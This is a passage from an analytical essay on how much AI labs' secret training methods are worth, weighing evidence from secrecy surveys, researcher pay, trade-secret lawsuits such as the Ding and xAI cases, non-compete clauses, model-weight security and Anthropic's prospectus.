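The first, known as the Yale survey, appears in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987). In it, 650 research managers in 130 lines of business answered questions about how companies keep competitors from taking the profits of an invention. They answered for their industry as a whole, so that nobody had to reveal an employer's own practices. In most industries, managers did not regard patents as one of the important ways to profit from an invention. They relied more on being first, on improving through production experience, on sales and service, and on secrecy. The pharmaceutical industry was the main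 exception.

In *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) reported on a second survey, of 1,478 industrial laboratories, run from Carnegie Mellon University in 1994. They asked what percentage of a company's recent innovations each kind of protection had worked for, rather than how effective it was in general. Companies in most manufacturing industries emphasised secrecy and a head start over competitors most, and patents least. Secrecy about new products also seemed to have become much more common since the Yale survey.

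Secrecy was often the main protection for new production processes in industries such as chemicals and semiconductors. A training recipe resembles a production process because customers can examine the finished model but not the steps used to make it. Based on other industries, we would expect a lab with a commercial product to keep its recipe secret whether its ideas were exceptional or ordinary. Makers of car parts also relied heavily on secrecy, and few people would take this as evidence that ideas set the pace of progress in their industry.

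The surveys can't show how much each secret was worth. Cohen and colleagues point out that the innovations a company protects in a particular way might be only a tenth of its total but account for 90% of the value. Both surveys also covered manufacturing, and the Yale sample excluded companies without publicly traded shares, so it probably contained too few start-ups. Still, the surveys provide a baseline, and by that standard OpenAI began to behave like an ordinary industrial company when it stopped publishing its methods.

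Levin and colleagues also suggest that strong protection of individual inventions may slow everyone down where each advance builds on earlier ones. They give the example of the semiconductor industry in the 1950s and 1960s, whose rapid progress might have been impossible under strong protection. If something similar holds for AI, labs' secrecy makes good ideas scarcer than they need to be, because each lab has to use compute to find out what another already knows.

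### What scientists give up for the freedom to publish

Even if secrecy is normal in industry, AI companies published a lot, partly because many scientists want to publish. A paper earns them credit from their peers and shows future employers what they can do, as the footnote in the transformer paper did for its eight authors. A lab that forbids publication may therefore have to pay more to hire the same person.

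Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, tried to measure how much more scientists are paid when they can't publish freely. Comparing salaries across scientists would mislead, because the best ones can get both high pay and freedom to publish. Stern instead compared job offers made to the same person, so that differences in ability couldn't explain differences between the offers. He surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs in 1998 and 1999. Of those, 66 had received more than one research offer, for a total of 166 offers.

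Employers who allowed publication offered about 25% less on average, or about $15,000 a year on a typical salary of about $60,000. Stern found this discount by comparing offers made to the same scientist. Without that comparison, the discount disappeared, as one would expect if better scientists get better offers in every respect.

The estimate probably rests on no more than a dozen or so offers that forbade publication, because more than 90% of the offers allowed it and Stern had usable pay data for only 123. The discount was smaller and only marginally significant when he excluded academic jobs, which differ from company jobs in many ways. He found firmer evidence that employers offering strong incentives to publish paid less than those offering weak ones, and this held for jobs outside universities too.

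A premium of that size would be expensive but affordable for a frontier lab. Suppose a lab employs 1,000 researchers at an average of $1 million a year and has to pay them 25% more because they can't publish. Secrecy then costs it $250 million a year. If the lab spends $10 billion a year on compute, its secrets need to be worth a 2.5% gain in compute efficiency to cover that cost.

The real cost could be quite different, since biologists in the 1990s may have cared more or less about publishing than AI researchers do today. Many AI researchers also own shares in their employer, so they benefit if secrecy keeps a rival from catching up. For *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about the pay they would require with and without the chance to publish. The answers varied widely, and some scientists seemed to see publishing as a burden. A company could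 save money by hiring people who don't care about publishing, but it might lose some of the scientists it most wants, because abler scientists tended to want more money to give publishing up.

### Did the embargo drive people out of DeepMind?

DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing research may have made it harder for the lab to keep staff. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers, found that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 people in research and advanced engineering for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 the ratio had fallen to about two, according to Nolan. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with the tighter rules, and Zeki's researchers thought the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

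The figures come from public information on 20,900 people at ten companies, and Zeki may have missed some staff. Even if the figures are accurate, they can't show that the rules caused the decline. Nolan reports the ratio only at the start and end of a period of more than three years, so a reader can't tell whether the decline began before or after the rules. The starting ratio may also be unusually high, because Google merged its Brain research team into DeepMind in April 2023 and transferred staff could have counted as arrivals.

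The ratio also depends on how fast a company grows. Zeki puts average annual growth since 2022 at 27% for DeepMind and 152% for Anthropic. If a tenth of the staff left each year at both companies, DeepMind would have to hire 3.7 people for each one who left, and Anthropic about 16. Anthropic's ratio of 22 in 2025 therefore doesn't mean that its staff were far less likely to leave than DeepMind's, and DeepMind's ratio could fall just because it hired more slowly.

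DeepMind staff had many other reasons to leave. Five current and former employees told Nolan about large cash offers from competitors, the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, low morale, and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. Fortune (2026) also described missed release deadlines for a Gemini model and a staff revolt over defence work. One former engineer complained to Nolan that people who had joined a research lab suddenly had to build products for Google. The publication rules were part of that shift from research to products, which makes their effect even harder to isolate.

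Where people went after leaving suggests that the publishing rules were not the main reason they left. In the year before August 2026, 25% of them went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Someone who left mainly to publish training methods would be unlikely to choose OpenAI or Anthropic. Scientific freedom may have mattered more to the other 40%, some of whom left to start companies. Hurd said that the more research-minded staff were looking for opportunities elsewhere. Still, the figures suggest that labs can recruit many good researchers without letting them publish their most valuable work, at least when they offer enough money and interesting problems.

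### DeepSeek's openness

Some labs still publish their methods in detail. The best known is DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Its December 2024 report on the V3 model described the architecture, the training schedule, several engineering techniques for saving compute, and the total training time of about 2.8 million chip-hours. A month later it published the method behind R1, a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's, and included two approaches that had failed, which researchers rarely share. Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu have also published technical reports on their open-weight models.

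These companies give away training methods that seem to be worth a lot. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, explained why his company does so in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. He said that secrecy protects a company only briefly when a technology is changing so fast, and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. In his view, DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, which gained know-how and learned to innovate as it worked, and the company lost nothing by publishing. He added that technical people feel accomplished when others follow their work, and that openness makes a company more attractive to them.

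Liang had an interest in saying this, since the interview was a chance to attract recruits. But his explanation fits what Stern found about biologists, and it distinguishes between kinds of ideas. Liang thinks a published recipe soon loses its exclusive value anyway, while the team's know-how and judgment stay with the company. A company that believes this could give away every recipe and still pay researchers a great deal.

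DeepSeek's openness is weak evidence that recipes have little value, because DeepSeek was not the leading lab at the time. A lab that is behind can publish without giving the leaders much, since they may already use the same methods or better ones. In return it gets attention, recruits, and outside programmers who improve its software. Publishing also makes it harder for competitors to charge high prices for closed models. A follower may therefore gain from sharing whether or not ideas are valuable, so the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is close to 1.

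DeepSeek took a risk by publishing its methods for saving compute, since the largest American labs had more chips and could have gained more from the methods than DeepSeek did. This suggests that Liang either expected those labs to have similar techniques already or didn't mind helping them. The second is plausible, because his hedge fund paid for the research and he was under less pressure than most founders to earn a profit from it. DeepSeek still withheld the text it trained its models on, as Meta did with Llama 3.

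If labs are open because they are behind, they should become more secretive as they catch up. Meta only partly fits this pattern, since it closed its main models without clearly overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic. A better test would be whether DeepSeek or another Chinese lab, if it took the lead, published the method that got it there.

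## What lawsuits, contracts and security measures reveal

Labs also protect their ideas in ways that are more expensive than keeping quiet. They sue former engineers and pay researchers to stay at home for a year. A lawsuit also forces the lab to describe its secrets to a judge, and the court files sometimes show what the lab is trying to protect.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of internal documents between 2022 and 2023 while he looked for work at Chinese start-ups and then founded one. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his pitch from a company document, in which he wrote of Google's computing platform, "We just need to replicate and upgrade it".

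The 105 documents at the center of the trial all concerned how Google designs, builds and connects its specialised AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). They contained engineering know-how for building an AI supercomputer, not for training a model on it. A better way to link thousands of chips gives a company more usable compute for its money. Someone who thinks compute determines how fast AI advances would therefore expect a thief to want these documents, so the case is weak evidence that training methods are valuable.

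Prosecutors said the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a machine that had taken Google over ten years and millions of dollars to build. His lawyers replied that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the files, and that some of the information was already public in patents.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew he would benefit the Chinese government. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to the Vietnamese outlet Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria considered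 too lenient. Under the federal guidelines, that range rises steeply with the loss a thief caused or intended, so a range this low suggests that no large loss was proven.

*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Restitution repays a victim's losses, and Google still had its documents, so the sum isn't an estimate of what they were worth. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers argued that Google had lost nothing, citing the judge's finding that Ding never used the files to build a product. A competent rival might have got far more out of the files.

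Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, as Hess reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

### xAI against its engineer and against OpenAI

xAI's lawsuits come closer to the methods that train models. In August 2025 the company sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok model and then received a job offer from OpenAI. xAI accused him of taking confidential files, and claimed that they could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of engineering. Li denies wrongdoing, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*.

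A month later xAI sued OpenAI as well, alleging that eight former employees had taken source code and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI (Qazinform, *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*). The trade-secret litigator Tishler (2025), in *XAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, lists the secrets xAI claimed in its revised complaint. They include Grok's code, architecture and training processes, which together amount to a recipe. They also include the design of computing clusters, the cabling and cooling of data centres, product plans and the prices xAI pays its suppliers. Much of this would be worth money to a rival but would not improve its models.

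Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had alleged nothing about OpenAI's own conduct. xAI then narrowed its case to a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and in later-stage training techniques that Li understood, according to ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*. If that is true, OpenAI wanted an idea, or at least someone with the know-how to carry it out. OpenAI says Li never worked for it and that it never acquired any xAI secrets.

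On June 15 Lin dismissed the case for good. She wrote that asking job candidates about their past work is routine, and that a ruling for xAI could make employers liable whenever they ask. Her decision did not resolve xAI's separate suit against Li.

xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI is weak evidence of how much xAI's methods are worth, because Elon Musk, who controls xAI, has other reasons to sue. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that four weeks before the judge dismissed the suit, Musk lost a $150 billion case accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. A lawsuit can also deter other employees from leaving, regardless of what they know.

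### Why the cases are about files

Ding and the former xAI employees were accused of taking mainly code, designs and documents. Neither company's case was based on an idea that could be stated in a sentence. This doesn't show that such ideas are worth little, because the law and the available evidence both favour cases about files. A company's servers record downloads, but the company usually has no record of what a former employee says at a new job.

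It is also hard to prove that a rival used a stolen method. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, discusses this difficulty. Suppose an engineer tells a new employer that a certain training method fails on large models, and the employer cancels an experiment and saves $50 million. Neither the finished model nor its code would contain any trace of what the engineer said. Lawsuits over this kind of know-how would therefore be rare even if it were extremely valuable.

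The values that companies claim in court are also unreliable. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main federal law on the subject, the company that sues must show that its information is valuable because others don't know it and can't easily find it out. An appeals court recently overturned a $40 million verdict because the jury was wrongly told that the defendant had the burden of proof on the second point, according to Debevoise's *Trade Secrets Spotlight Newsletter* (2026). A company that described its secret as a modest improvement would weaken its case and might reduce its damages, so xAI had a strong incentive to claim billions.

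A settlement is better evidence, because the company on the other side has to pay. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer in Google's self-driving car project, downloaded thousands of files before he left and later worked for Uber. The judge who sentenced him in 2020 called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen and ordered him to pay $756,499 in restitution, according to the US Department of Justice. In 2018, Uber had settled a civil suit over the same affair with shares worth about $245 million, more than 300 times the restitution. Uber was also paying to end a damaging trial and remove the risk that a court would halt its self-driving programme, so the settlement doesn't show the price of the designs alone.

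### Paying people to wait

A non-compete clause bars someone who leaves a company from working for a competitor for a set period. British courts enforce such clauses if they last no longer than the employer needs to protect a legitimate interest. Some employers keep paying the person during that time, which is known as garden leave.

Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes to keep some staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year, some of them on full pay. Six months was common for people who worked on Gemini, and some senior researchers had a year. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind staff contacted him in despair every week to ask how to escape the clauses. Google said it used non-competes selectively.

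When a lab pays a departing researcher to wait before joining a competitor, the pay shows the minimum the lab thinks the delay is worth. Suppose DeepMind pays a researcher $1.2 million a year and enforces a 12-month noncompete clause. It could release the researcher and stop paying immediately, so it must think each month of delay is worth at least $100,000. For someone who earns $400,000 a year and waits six months, the minimum is about $33,000 a month, or $200,000 in total.

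These minimums are low for a frontier lab. A method that makes a rival's computing 1% more efficient saves that rival about $8.3 million a month if it spends $10 billion a year on compute. Paying the $100,000 would be worthwhile if DeepMind would otherwise lose even 1.2% of what its rival gained. The practice shows that DeepMind thinks its departing staff know something useful, but a fairly small secret would be enough to justify it. The true cost is somewhat higher, because researchers who know about the clause may turn down the job or ask for more money.

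DeepMind's longest non-compete clause lasts 12 months, twice as long as its embargo on strategic papers. That could mean managers expect a researcher's know-how and judgment to stay useful longer than the contents of a paper. But British courts seldom enforce a non-compete of much more than 12 months, so the law may explain why DeepMind's clauses aren't longer.

Almost all non-compete agreements have been void since 1872 in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Courts there have also refused to bar people from a job on the theory that they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets. A researcher can leave one lab and immediately join another, as long as they keep confidential information to themselves.

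Labs in California therefore have to rely on keeping secrets from their own staff and on making it expensive to leave, for example with shares that an employee loses by quitting early. This complicates comparisons of pay, because some of the pay in California may be for what a contract would secure in Britain. If a year's delay in London is worth $1.2 million to a lab, it should be willing to pay up to that much extra to keep an equally good researcher in San Francisco for another year.

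California's ban on non-competes may also help the field while it hurts individual companies. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that the ban was one reason Silicon Valley outgrew the technology district around Boston, where employers could enforce non-competes. Engineers in California took their know-how from company to company, so each firm lost secrets sooner but learned from the others.

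### Weights and algorithmic secrets

A thief could steal a lab's algorithmic secrets or its trained model, which consists of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Labs' published security commitments deal mostly with weights.

The standard reference is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They identified 38 ways an attacker could steal weights and defined five levels of security, from a defence against amateurs to one that could probably stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. They thought labs could not yet reach the highest level without government help. Google DeepMind uses the RAND levels in its Frontier Safety Framework to specify how well it should protect the weights of models with dangerous abilities. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put in place more than 100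 security controls to protect the weights of its most capable models, mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers.

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights. The limit works because weights take up so much space. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy it, which gives the security team time to notice. A hundred-page description of how to train the model would take less than a second to copy, and an employee could memorize the main points. The limit therefore wouldn't protect the secrets of "a few lines of code" that Amodei warned about.

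Labs may say more about protecting weights than ideas because weights are easier to protect, not because they are worth more. Public safety is another reason. Safety policies concentrate on weights because anyone who steals a dangerous model can remove its safeguards and use it the same day.

Stolen weights are worth most to someone with too few chips to train the model, because the lab has already done the training. Algorithmic secrets are worth most to a competitor with plenty of chips. The secrets also stay useful longer, because a training method can improve the thief's next model too, while stolen weights lose much of their value when better models come out.

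OpenAI has accepted some loss of productivity to protect its methods. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had restricted staff access to information about sensitive algorithms and new products. While OpenAI was developing o1, only people admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices. Such rules stop researchers from helping each other. If they made research 2% less productive at a lab that spends $5 billion a year on experiments, they would waste about $100 million a year. OpenAI must think that protecting its methods is worth some loss of this kind, though the rules also guard against leaks to journalists and spoiled product launches.

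### Aschenbrenner's estimate

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that if American labs could keep their algorithmic secrets from China, the secrets could easily be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. OpenAI had dismissed him two months earlier over what it called a leak. He said a memo he had written about the company's poor security was part of the reason.

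He estimated that better algorithms improve compute efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly 3.2x, and that teaching models to use their abilities better brings further gains. He expected American labs to be years ahead of Chinese ones if nothing leaked. At 3.2x a year, a two-year lead would mean a 10x advantage in compute efficiency, and a four-year lead 100x. By comparison, he guessed that American limits on chip exports had made compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese labs. By his account, the labs were leaking the secrets behind their algorithmic lead while the government imposed heavy costs on chip companies.

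The 3.2x yearly rate is less controversial than the number of years. Amodei's estimate of the yearly gain is higher, at fourfold. But if rivals catch up within six months, secrets are worth only about 1.8x at Aschenbrenner's rate, close to the 2x that sceptics granted in the Llama 3 debate. Someone who expects ideas to spread faster than Aschenbrenner does could therefore accept his rate of progress and still reject the 100x.

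DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng holds nearly the opposite view and thinks secrecy protects a company only briefly. Much of the direct criticism of Aschenbrenner was not about the estimate. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, also expected very rapid progress but objected to the race with China that Aschenbrenner wanted America to win.

Aschenbrenner wrote that the labs' security was hardly better than an ordinary start-up's. If a lab's secrets were worth as much as a cluster ten times larger, we would expect it to guard them much better. He answered that each lab has the wrong incentives, since it might lose its lead over American competitors if security measures slowed its research by 10%, even if those measures would benefit the whole country. This is plausible, but it also means we can't judge what the secrets are worth to the country from labs' spending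 on security, because each lab considers only its own gains and losses.

He has since acquired a financial interest in how people see AI, because he founded an investment fund that gains if investors come to share his expectations. The fund, Situational Awareness LP, managed more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal. Its disclosed shareholdings have leaned towards chips, data centres and electricity, which are bets on demand for compute. These holdings don't contradict his claim about secrets, since he thinks compute and algorithms matter about equally and the leading labs weren't publicly traded.

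### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public share sale, became public on October 26, 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned in the filing that hackers could access its proprietary data, including information about its models and other intellectual property. The attackers might be states or insiders. Someone could take a job at Anthropic under a false identity or pressure an existing employee to hand over information.

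CBS News reports no estimate of how much such a theft would cost. The warning covers both models and other intellectual property, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic worries more about its weights or its training methods.

Prospectuses tend to make risks look larger than companies believe they are, because American investors can sue over an important risk that a company failed to mention, while companies seldom get into trouble for unnecessary warnings. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages and includes human extinction (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Almost any software company would list theft of its intellectual property as a risk.

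Anthropic's size gives its lawyers another reason to mention theft. Investors were expected to value the company at more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News. At $1 trillion, a theft that reduced Anthropic's value by only 0.1% would cost its shareholders $1 billion. The prospectus's spending figures are better evidence of what Anthropic values than the mention of theft, because they record choices the company has already made.

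## What researchers are paid, and what the pay is for

The most reliable figures on pay come from accounts that companies must file by law. Visa applications are also dependable, though they give only base salaries. Averages that journalists take from confidential documents are less certain. Reports of single offers, such as Meta's $100 million offers, are the weakest evidence, because they usually come from people with a reason to name a high or low number.

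### OpenAI in London, and Anthropic

OpenAI's British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025. It spent £87.4 million on their wages, £167.8 million on shares for them, and about £2.8 million on pensions and other benefits, according to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家, citing the Guardian, reports that wages and shares averaged about £2.3 million per person, up from £1.1 million in 2024.

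Employees did not get all of this in cash. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* explains that the share figure is a cost the company recorded for the year, and that staff can in practice sell only when OpenAI arranges a sale to investors. It is also unclear how much of the increase came from OpenAI deciding to pay people more. Its valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $500 billion a year later. If OpenAI promises new staff a fixed number of shares, the higher share price alone raises the recorded cost. If it promises a dollar amount, the increase means it either became willing to pay much more for the same people or hired more senior ones. City AM's *OpenAI* reported that the subsidiary doubled its staff in 2025, after growing from 19 to 55 the year before.

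The average also covers people in sales, marketing and government affairs. British Business Excellence Awards, a business site, put the number of researchers in London at around 30. If the other 80 people averaged £1 million each, those 30 would have averaged about £5.8 million. But the subsidiary recorded spending only £117.8 million on research and development. If that includes all the researchers' pay, 30 researchers could have averaged at most £3.9 million. The subsidiary's profit of £20.3 million doesn't show whether the researchers were worth their pay, because its American parent repays its costs and adds a margin.

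Anthropic seems to have paid its British staff less than OpenAI paid its employees. City AM's *Anthropic* reports that staff costs in the company's 2024 British accounts were almost £560,000 per employee. That is about half of OpenAI's average that year, though the two companies may count shares differently.

The pay figures in Anthropic's prospectus cover the whole company. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on its staff between July and September 2026, when it had about 5,300 employees. That comes to $322,000 each for the quarter, or about $1.3 million a year, nearly two-thirds of it in shares. Teknofilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado* points out that this calculation uses the number of employees at the end of the quarter. Anthropic was growing fast, so the true cost per person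 was probably somewhat higher.

These figures also leave out a large part of what Anthropic had promised, because some share awards counted as an expense only once the company listed its shares. According to *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars*, the listing would add $8.2 billion in expenses on the first day and a further $24.1 billion over about two years. The $24.1 billion alone is about $4.5 million per employee.

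### What a grant was worth when the lab made it

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. An employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million once they could claim it all, according to a New York Times analysis of the prospectus (Weinberg, *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*). Anthropic only decided to give that person options on $1 million of stock. The rest came from investors, who came to value the company more highly.

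Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari* relays estimates, reported by CNN, that about 600 employees hold shares worth more than $100 million each and that 96% of the staff hold more than $1 million. The estimates come from Hill.com, which tracks shares in private companies. Its founder, Andrew Benson, told CNN that arriving early mattered more than being senior. A junior employee who joined in 2023 or 2024 has probably done much better than a senior one who joined at the start of 2026. A list of Anthropic's richest employees would therefore reflect when they joined more than how good their ideas were.

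### Salaries in visa applications

American employers that sponsor a foreign worker for an H-1B visa must report the worker's base salary to the government. The Russian business magazine Инк summarised OpenAI's filings for more than 160 positions. Researchers earned between $245,000 and $685,000, hardware engineers between $250,000 and $555,000, and software engineers between $170,000 and $490,000.

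Anthropic's filings included two much higher base salaries, $1.12 million and $1.38 million, according to PSM7's *Скільки заробляють співробітники Anthropic*. Both people were titled "Member of Technical Staff", which labs call researchers, engineers and managers alike, so the title doesn't show what Anthropic was paying them to do. Its job advertisements are a little more specific. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* gives a range of $350,000 to $850,000 for "staff software engineering", where "staff" means a senior grade.

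Base salary is the smaller part of the pay. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, calls that average the highest of any technology start-up in history. The figure comes from the Wall Street Journal and covers about 4,000 employees. It looks credible because the London accounts show about $2 million in shares per person. The London average could be higher because researchers may make up more of the staff there, as it is OpenAI's largest research centre abroad.

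### Meta's offers in 2025

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. According to Xataka, he claimed that none of them had accepted yet. According to 宁明亮, Meta denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who had just left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, wrote publicly that the three of them had not received $100 million for signing.

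Altman had a reason to give a high figure, since an employee who then got a smaller offer from Meta might feel slighted. A month later, Benjamin Mann of Anthropic treated the $100 million as a total over four years rather than a payment on the first day.

WIRED reported in July 2025 that Meta had offered some top researchers up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said people were misrepresenting the size and structure of the packages.

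Reports about three named people give more detail:

- **Ruoming Pang** led the team that built Apple's AI models. Bloomberg reported that Meta hired him with a package worth more than $200 million over several years.
- **Matt Deitke**, a 24-year-old researcher, had co-founded a small start-up. According to the New York Times, he turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million, of which he might receive up to $100 million in the first year.
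- **Andrew Tulloch** had co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by former OpenAI staff. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered him a package that could be worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. He declined. Stone called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous".

The $1.5 billion figure for Tulloch assumed top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's share price, so it combined the value of a grant with gains that might never come. He joined Meta in October 2025, but the terms aren't public. Only the figures for Pang and Deitke are for packages they reportedly accepted. Deitke's comes to about $62 million a year, which is exceptional even among leading researchers. Infobae reports that top researchers' pay has risen by 50% since 2022 and exceeds $10 million a year in some cases.

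### Offers in 2026

Chinese companies have since begun to bid against the American labs. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has a model-building team called Seed. If a researcher has offers from OpenAI and Anthropic, Seed tries to pay 50% more, according to a person familiar with the team. World Journal's *這些行業年薪百萬不少見 中國公司更開「高50%」搶人才* reports this, citing the technology news site Rest of World.

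Pay in China has also risen quickly. According to *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report by the business outlet 36Kr carried on the financial site 华尔街见闻, a few people in each company's model team can earn more than 100 million yuan a year, or about $15 million. Each large company has another 10 to 20 people on more than 10 million yuan. The most sought-after new graduates get 5 million or more, part of it in options and bonuses. An ordinary researcher now expects at least 2 million, twice as much as a year earlier, and some doctoral interns earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day.

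Most of these figures come from headhunters and anonymous employees, so they are no more reliable than the reports about Meta. 宁明亮 warns that a widely repeated story about new graduates being paid 8 million yuan is based on headhunters and social media posts, and that no company has confirmed it.

### Hiring a team and licensing its technology

A large company can also hire a start-up's founders and best staff while paying the start-up for a licence to its technology. The licence fee goes mainly to the start-up's investors. 宁明亮 counts at least six such deals in a little over two years, with disclosed payments of more than $40 billion in total:

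| Buyer and start-up | Reported payment |
|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | $620 million for a licence, $30 million for a promise not to sue |
| Amazon and Adept | about $330 million |
| Google and Character.AI | $2.7 billion |
| Google and Windsurf | about $2.4 billion |
| Meta and Scale AI | about $14.9 billion, including a 49% stake |
| Nvidia and Groq | $20 billion |

Most of that total had little to do with ideas for training models. About $35 billion of it came from the deals with Groq, which designs chips for running finished models, and Scale AI, which supplies training data. The deal structure also lets a buyer avoid the long antitrust review that a takeover would require, which is worth money in a fast-moving market. The US Federal Trade Commission announced in January 2026 that it would examine such deals, but it hasn't yet published a conclusion.

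Google's $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI looks more like a payment for researchers. It brought the company's two founders back to Google, including Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, and Disney set the opening bid for some of its remaining technology licences at $20 million. The drop in price suggests that Google paid mostly for the people, but the technology had two years to become outdated, and Disney was bidding for only part of it. Google's fee also had to satisfy investors who could have obstructed the deal, so it isn't the price of Shazeer's ideas.

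### Five explanations of what the pay buys

A lab that offers a researcher tens of millions of dollars may want a rival's recipes, the researcher's future ideas, or their skill at running very large training jobs. It may also want to take the person away from a competitor or impress investors. These motives can overlap, but they lead to different predictions.

| What the lab is buying | Who should get the most | What happens to the value after the person leaves their old lab | Do infrastructure engineers earn as much? |
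|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's recipes | People who built the leading lab's newest model | It falls within months, as others catch up | Yes, if they know how the rival runs its chips |
| Future ideas | People with original work behind them, wherever they did it | It lasts for years | Usually not |
| Skill at large training runs | The few people who have led such runs | It fades slowly, as methods and equipment change | Yes |
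| Denial of staff to rivals | People whom a rival can't easily replace | It disappears once they have left the rival for good | Yes, if they are hard to replace |
| A signal to investors | Famous people | It lasts as long as their fame | No |

Comparing offers made to researchers before and after a year of garden leave would best show how the value of what they know decays. If offers dropped sharply, labs would mainly be buying recipes. Nobody has published such a comparison, so most of the evidence concerns who gets the money.

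### Recipes

Chinese researchers use the word "recipe" too, and according to 华尔街见闻, companies compete for core staff to get recipes. One full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in compute, sometimes more than 100 million. If a researcher paid 10 million yuan a year prevents one failed run that would have cost 50 million, the saving covers five years of the researcher's pay.

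The report gives two examples. Zhou Chang led Alibaba's work on training models with both text and images. He moved to ByteDance in the second half of 2024 for a package of more than 10 million yuan a year, and ByteDance soon made a breakthrough in the same field. His work there became the basis of Seedance, its successful video model. Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5, moved from Zhipu to Moonshot AI in 2026. Moonshot's report on its K3 model lists him as an author. An industry source said he mainly worked on training K3 to write software as an agent, which was Zhipu's strength.

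In both cases the person's new work matched the old employer's strengths, as one would expect if companies were buying recipes. But a company that wanted future ideas or practical skill would also hire someone experienced in the relevant field. ByteDance had plenty of compute and many other researchers, so it might have made the same progress a little later without Zhou. One would need to know whether he reused Alibaba's methods or developed new ones to separate these explanations, and that isn't clear from the report.

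It also contains evidence that recipes are not the main reason for high pay. In interviews, some candidates tell the other company how their team works, and interviews have become the most common way for technical details to leak. A company that can learn a method in an interview doesn't need to pay the candidate for four years to get it. It may still need someone who can get the method to work, but then it is paying for skill.

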